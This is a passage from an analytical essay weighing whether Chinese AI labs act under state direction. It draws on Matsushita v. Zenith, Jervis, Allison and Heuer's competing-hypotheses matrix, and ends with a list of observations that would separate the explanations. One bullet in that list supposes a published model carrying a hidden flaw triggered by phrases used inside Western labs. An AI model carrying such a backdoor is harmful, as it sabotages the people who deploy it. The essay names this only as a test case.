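The U.S. Supreme Court considered a very similar accusation in *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986). Two American companies, Zenith and National Union Electric, alleged that Japanese television makers had conspired against them since as early as 1953. The Japanese companies supposedly charged high prices at home and used the profits to sell at a loss in America. The alleged plan was to drive the American makers out of business, then raise American prices to recover the losses.

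The American companies had more evidence than anyone has published about Chinese AI. The Japanese makers met regularly, exchanged information about prices, and agreed that each would sell to only five American distributors. An expert estimated that the makers lost as much as 25% on their American sales. Over the 1970s the makers' combined share of the American market rose from a fifth or less to nearly half, and the number of American manufacturers fell from 19 to 13.

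Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) worked with the companies to set minimum prices for televisions exported to America. The companies then undercut those minimums with secret rebates, which they hid from American customs officers and from MITI itself. MITI was trying to keep prices up, but an American who knew only that it was discussing export prices with the manufacturers could easily have concluded that it was arranging the low prices.

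The Court ruled five to four that the evidence, as the lower court had analysed it, did not justify a trial. Justice Powell's majority opinion concentrated on motive, which depended on whether the companies could expect to recover their losses. The scheme would be much harder for 21 companies than for one, because they would have to divide the losses and each would be tempted to let the others bear them. After twenty years, the two largest sellers were still RCA and Zenith, both American. High prices, if they ever came, would attract new competitors. The Court quoted Frank Easterbrook, a judge and legal scholar, who suggested that these might include Korean manufacturers.

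The majority thought the companies had no sensible reason to conspire, so it asked for evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that they had acted independently. Low prices could not meet that test, since companies also cut prices to win customers. The judges worried that if courts readily inferred conspiracy from low prices, companies would be afraid to cut prices.

Justice White, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the majority had assumed the Japanese companies cared more about profit than growth. Given the evidence of long-term losses, he thought a jury should decide whether that was true. He also relied on an economist's report that described how the companies could harm American makers without planning to ruin them. According to the report, keeping prices high in Japan meant the companies sold fewer televisions there and had more left to export, which pushed American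 prices down.

The Supreme Court later limited the decision. In a 1992 case about Kodak photocopiers, it said that *Matsushita* had not placed a special burden on plaintiffs in such cases, whose inferences only have to be reasonable. Economists have attacked the assumption that selling at a loss seldom pays. Patrick Bolton, Joseph Brodley and Michael Riordan argued in 2000 that courts were relying on outdated theory. In one of their examples, a company cuts prices to make a rival's results look bad, so that the rival's investors lose confidence and stop funding it. OpenAI depends heavily on outside investors, so this version of predatory pricing fits AI better than the one the Court considered.

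American television makers did eventually lose. Zenith, by then the last major American-owned maker, sold a controlling stake to LG, a Korean company, in 1995. But no Japanese cartel ever collected the monopoly profits that were supposed to pay for the scheme, which supports the majority's view that it made little business sense. The American makers' decline also shows how badly a lawful price war can hurt an industry.

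#### What carries over to AI

The Court's rule about ambiguous conduct is close to Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio near one. An act that fits competition as well as it fits conspiracy isn't evidence for one over the other. The point about cheating also applies to Chinese labs in a joint price campaign, since each would want the others to take the losses. Somebody would also have to settle each lab's share.

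Other parts of the Court's reasoning apply poorly to Chinese AI. White's objection that companies may value growth over profit applies with more force to a state, which can ignore profit, than it did to Sony or Toshiba. The Court could also point to two decades in which the alleged conspiracy had failed, whereas DeepSeek released R1 less than two years ago.

The American companies also had several years to demand documents from the defendants, and the evidence filled 40 volumes. Nobody has that kind of access to Chinese labs or ministries. Finding no plan after such a search would be strong evidence against one, but finding none in newspapers and company filings is much weaker evidence.

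Finally, the Court chose to miss some conspiracies rather than punish honest price cuts. An American official deciding whether to allow a Chinese model onto a military network has different priorities. A 15% chance of hostile direction may be enough for him to refuse, though it would be far too low to justify a public accusation.

### Why a rival looks more united than it is

Jervis gave a reason to be careful with any claim that Chinese labs and ministries act as a single unit. His ninth hypothesis is that actors tend to see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". Outsiders see the finished policy but not the quarrels behind it, so they look for a single rational plan, even though they know no such plan would explain their own government's decisions.

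He noticed the same habit in domestic politics and labour disputes. Managers and trade unionists each tend to believe that the other side takes orders from its headquarters, and Democrats and Republicans in Congress each see the other party as more disciplined. The mistake is easier to make when agents work far from their capital. In the late 1880s, Germany and the United States tried to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands kept provoking one another. Each government assumed that the other's agents were following instructions. A reader in Washington can make the same mistake about a subsidy from Hangzhou or a boast by a Moonshot engineer.

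Jervis also suggested that people forget how often evidence for their own view fits another view too. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway, but expected them to try to break out into the Atlantic. The first part of the route was the same for both destinations, so every sighting seemed to confirm the expectation until the Germans invaded. Much of the evidence about Chinese AI similarly fits both state direction and companies acting on their own. SecureWorld reports that American agencies read MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model as a sign that it had been watching for the release with its systems ready. That is good evidence that MiniMax was well organised, but it would need to be whether or not any official was involved.

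Jervis drew these hypotheses from diplomatic history and psychology experiments, and did not measure how often they hold. They should make us less confident of coordination, but a general tendency to overestimate it can't show that a particular campaign doesn't exist. Jervis conceded that leaders might sensibly prefer to err on the side of suspicion if trusting a hostile state would do them more harm than quarrelling with a friendly one. The hypotheses also apply to Beijing, where officials describe American measures as containment even though those measures often came out of disputes between departments.

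Even a real government decision may not express one intention. Graham Allison, then at Harvard, used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show why. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, examined the same events with three models:

- In the rational policy model, a government acts like one person who chooses the best way to reach a goal.
- In the organisational process model, its acts are the output of large organisations that follow their routines.
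- In the bureaucratic politics model, its acts come out of bargaining among officials who want different things.

The Soviet missile sites show how the second model differs from the first. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but its crews then built the sites without camouflage and in the layout they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. Allison's explanation was that different organisations had each done the job in their usual way. This is simpler than supposing that one mind planned everything and wanted both to hide the missiles and to reveal them. For the third model, he described what governments do as the result of "compromise, coalition, competition, and confusion", in a passage reproduced on the study-notes site Wikisum.

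The Manus order fits all three models. It may have been a considered decision to keep technology in China, which is what people assume when they ask what "China" meant by it. The investment-review office may have been following its usual practice of stopping investments that look risky. Or officials who worried about losing engineers may have joined others who wanted something to trade at the summit with Trump. Outsiders can't tell which is right, and two could be true together.

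In his review *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein contended that a later edition of Allison's book neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the original conceptual problems. The bargaining model may also suit Beijing less well when Xi Jinping takes a personal interest, since few officials would keep bargaining with him. It seems more useful for explaining routine subsidies than decisions made at the top.

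### Comparing the explanations side by side

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a method to stop analysts from just collecting support for the theory they like best. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he tells them to first list the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see things differently, because people are poor at thinking of every possibility alone. They then draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark how well each item fits each explanation. They look for evidence against each explanation and prefer the one with the least against it.

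Four facts from the AI case are enough to show how it works.

| Fact | Labs act free of the state | State builds up the industry, but labs choose prices and releases | State directs a campaign against Western labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs publish strong models free | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Labs undercut one another in 2024, and several raised prices in 2026 | Fits | Fits | Against |
| Developers reportedly asked the industry ministry what copying was acceptable | Fits | Fits | Against |
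| Officials reportedly told Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American money without clearance | Against | Fits | Slightly against |

The labs' free model releases don't help distinguish between the explanations because they are consistent with all of them, even though people mention them most. The order limiting American funding is evidence against the view that the labs are independent. It is also weak evidence against a campaign against Western labs, because it leaves the Chinese labs with less money to carry one out.

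Two of the four rows rest on anonymous sources. Without those rows, the price record still counts against a directed campaign, but nothing counts against complete independence. Rejecting complete independence therefore depends entirely on whether the report about American money is true.

The explanation in the middle column, "the state builds up the industry", is so broad that almost any fact would fit it, and fitting the facts gives it little support. It needs a sharper prediction, such as that officials will not step in when a lab raises its foreign prices.

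Dhami (2019) explains that intelligence agencies adopted such techniques to help analysts avoid bias, after failures like the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. But when Dhami's team tested Heuer's method on fifty intelligence analysts, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and the trained analysts often skipped steps. Someone still has to choose the rows and fill in the boxes, and a person who is already sure about Beijing can do both in ways that support that view. The main benefit is that others can see and dispute each judgment.

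### What would separate the explanations?

More examples of cheap, free or copied models will not help much. These observations would:

- Officials stop a lab from raising its foreign prices or from closing its best model. A lab and the state can look identical while they want the same thing, so a conflict between them is the best test of who decides. Alibaba and ByteDance have already made such choices without any known penalty, which is evidence against direction.
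- A state body covers a lab's losses on foreign sales but not on sales at home. This would suggest a policy aimed at foreign markets. Many governments subsidise exports to create jobs, though, so the strongest sign of hostile intent would be a payment that depended on an American rival's losses.
- Prices fall only where American labs compete. So far, DeepSeek's nearly identical prices in China and abroad point the other way.
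- Several labs hold back finished models and then release them together, shortly before an American lab sells shares. One lab might pick that week for the publicity. It would be much harder to explain why several of them gave up sales to wait for it.
- The labs pool the answers they have collected from Claude or GPT, or divide the collecting among themselves. That would show coordination between them, but not that the state arranged it.
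- Accused labs accept much higher costs to keep copying. At present they appear to watch their budgets, since SecureWorld describes systems that sort routes to American models by price. This fits a business slightly better than a well-funded state operation.
- State support ends once a Western competitor has failed, although the Chinese lab still needs it.
- A former official or employee describes an instruction about a particular price, release or target, and records confirm the account.
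- Researchers find a hidden flaw in a published model that appears only with phrases used inside Western labs. This could show sabotage, though not who ordered it.

Some of this information may become public without a leak. Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts as listed companies, and DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares. Accounting rules generally require listed companies to disclose significant government grants and their conditions. A grant tied to foreign prices would be hard to hide from auditors, but they would find no record of an instruction that an official gave the founder by phone.
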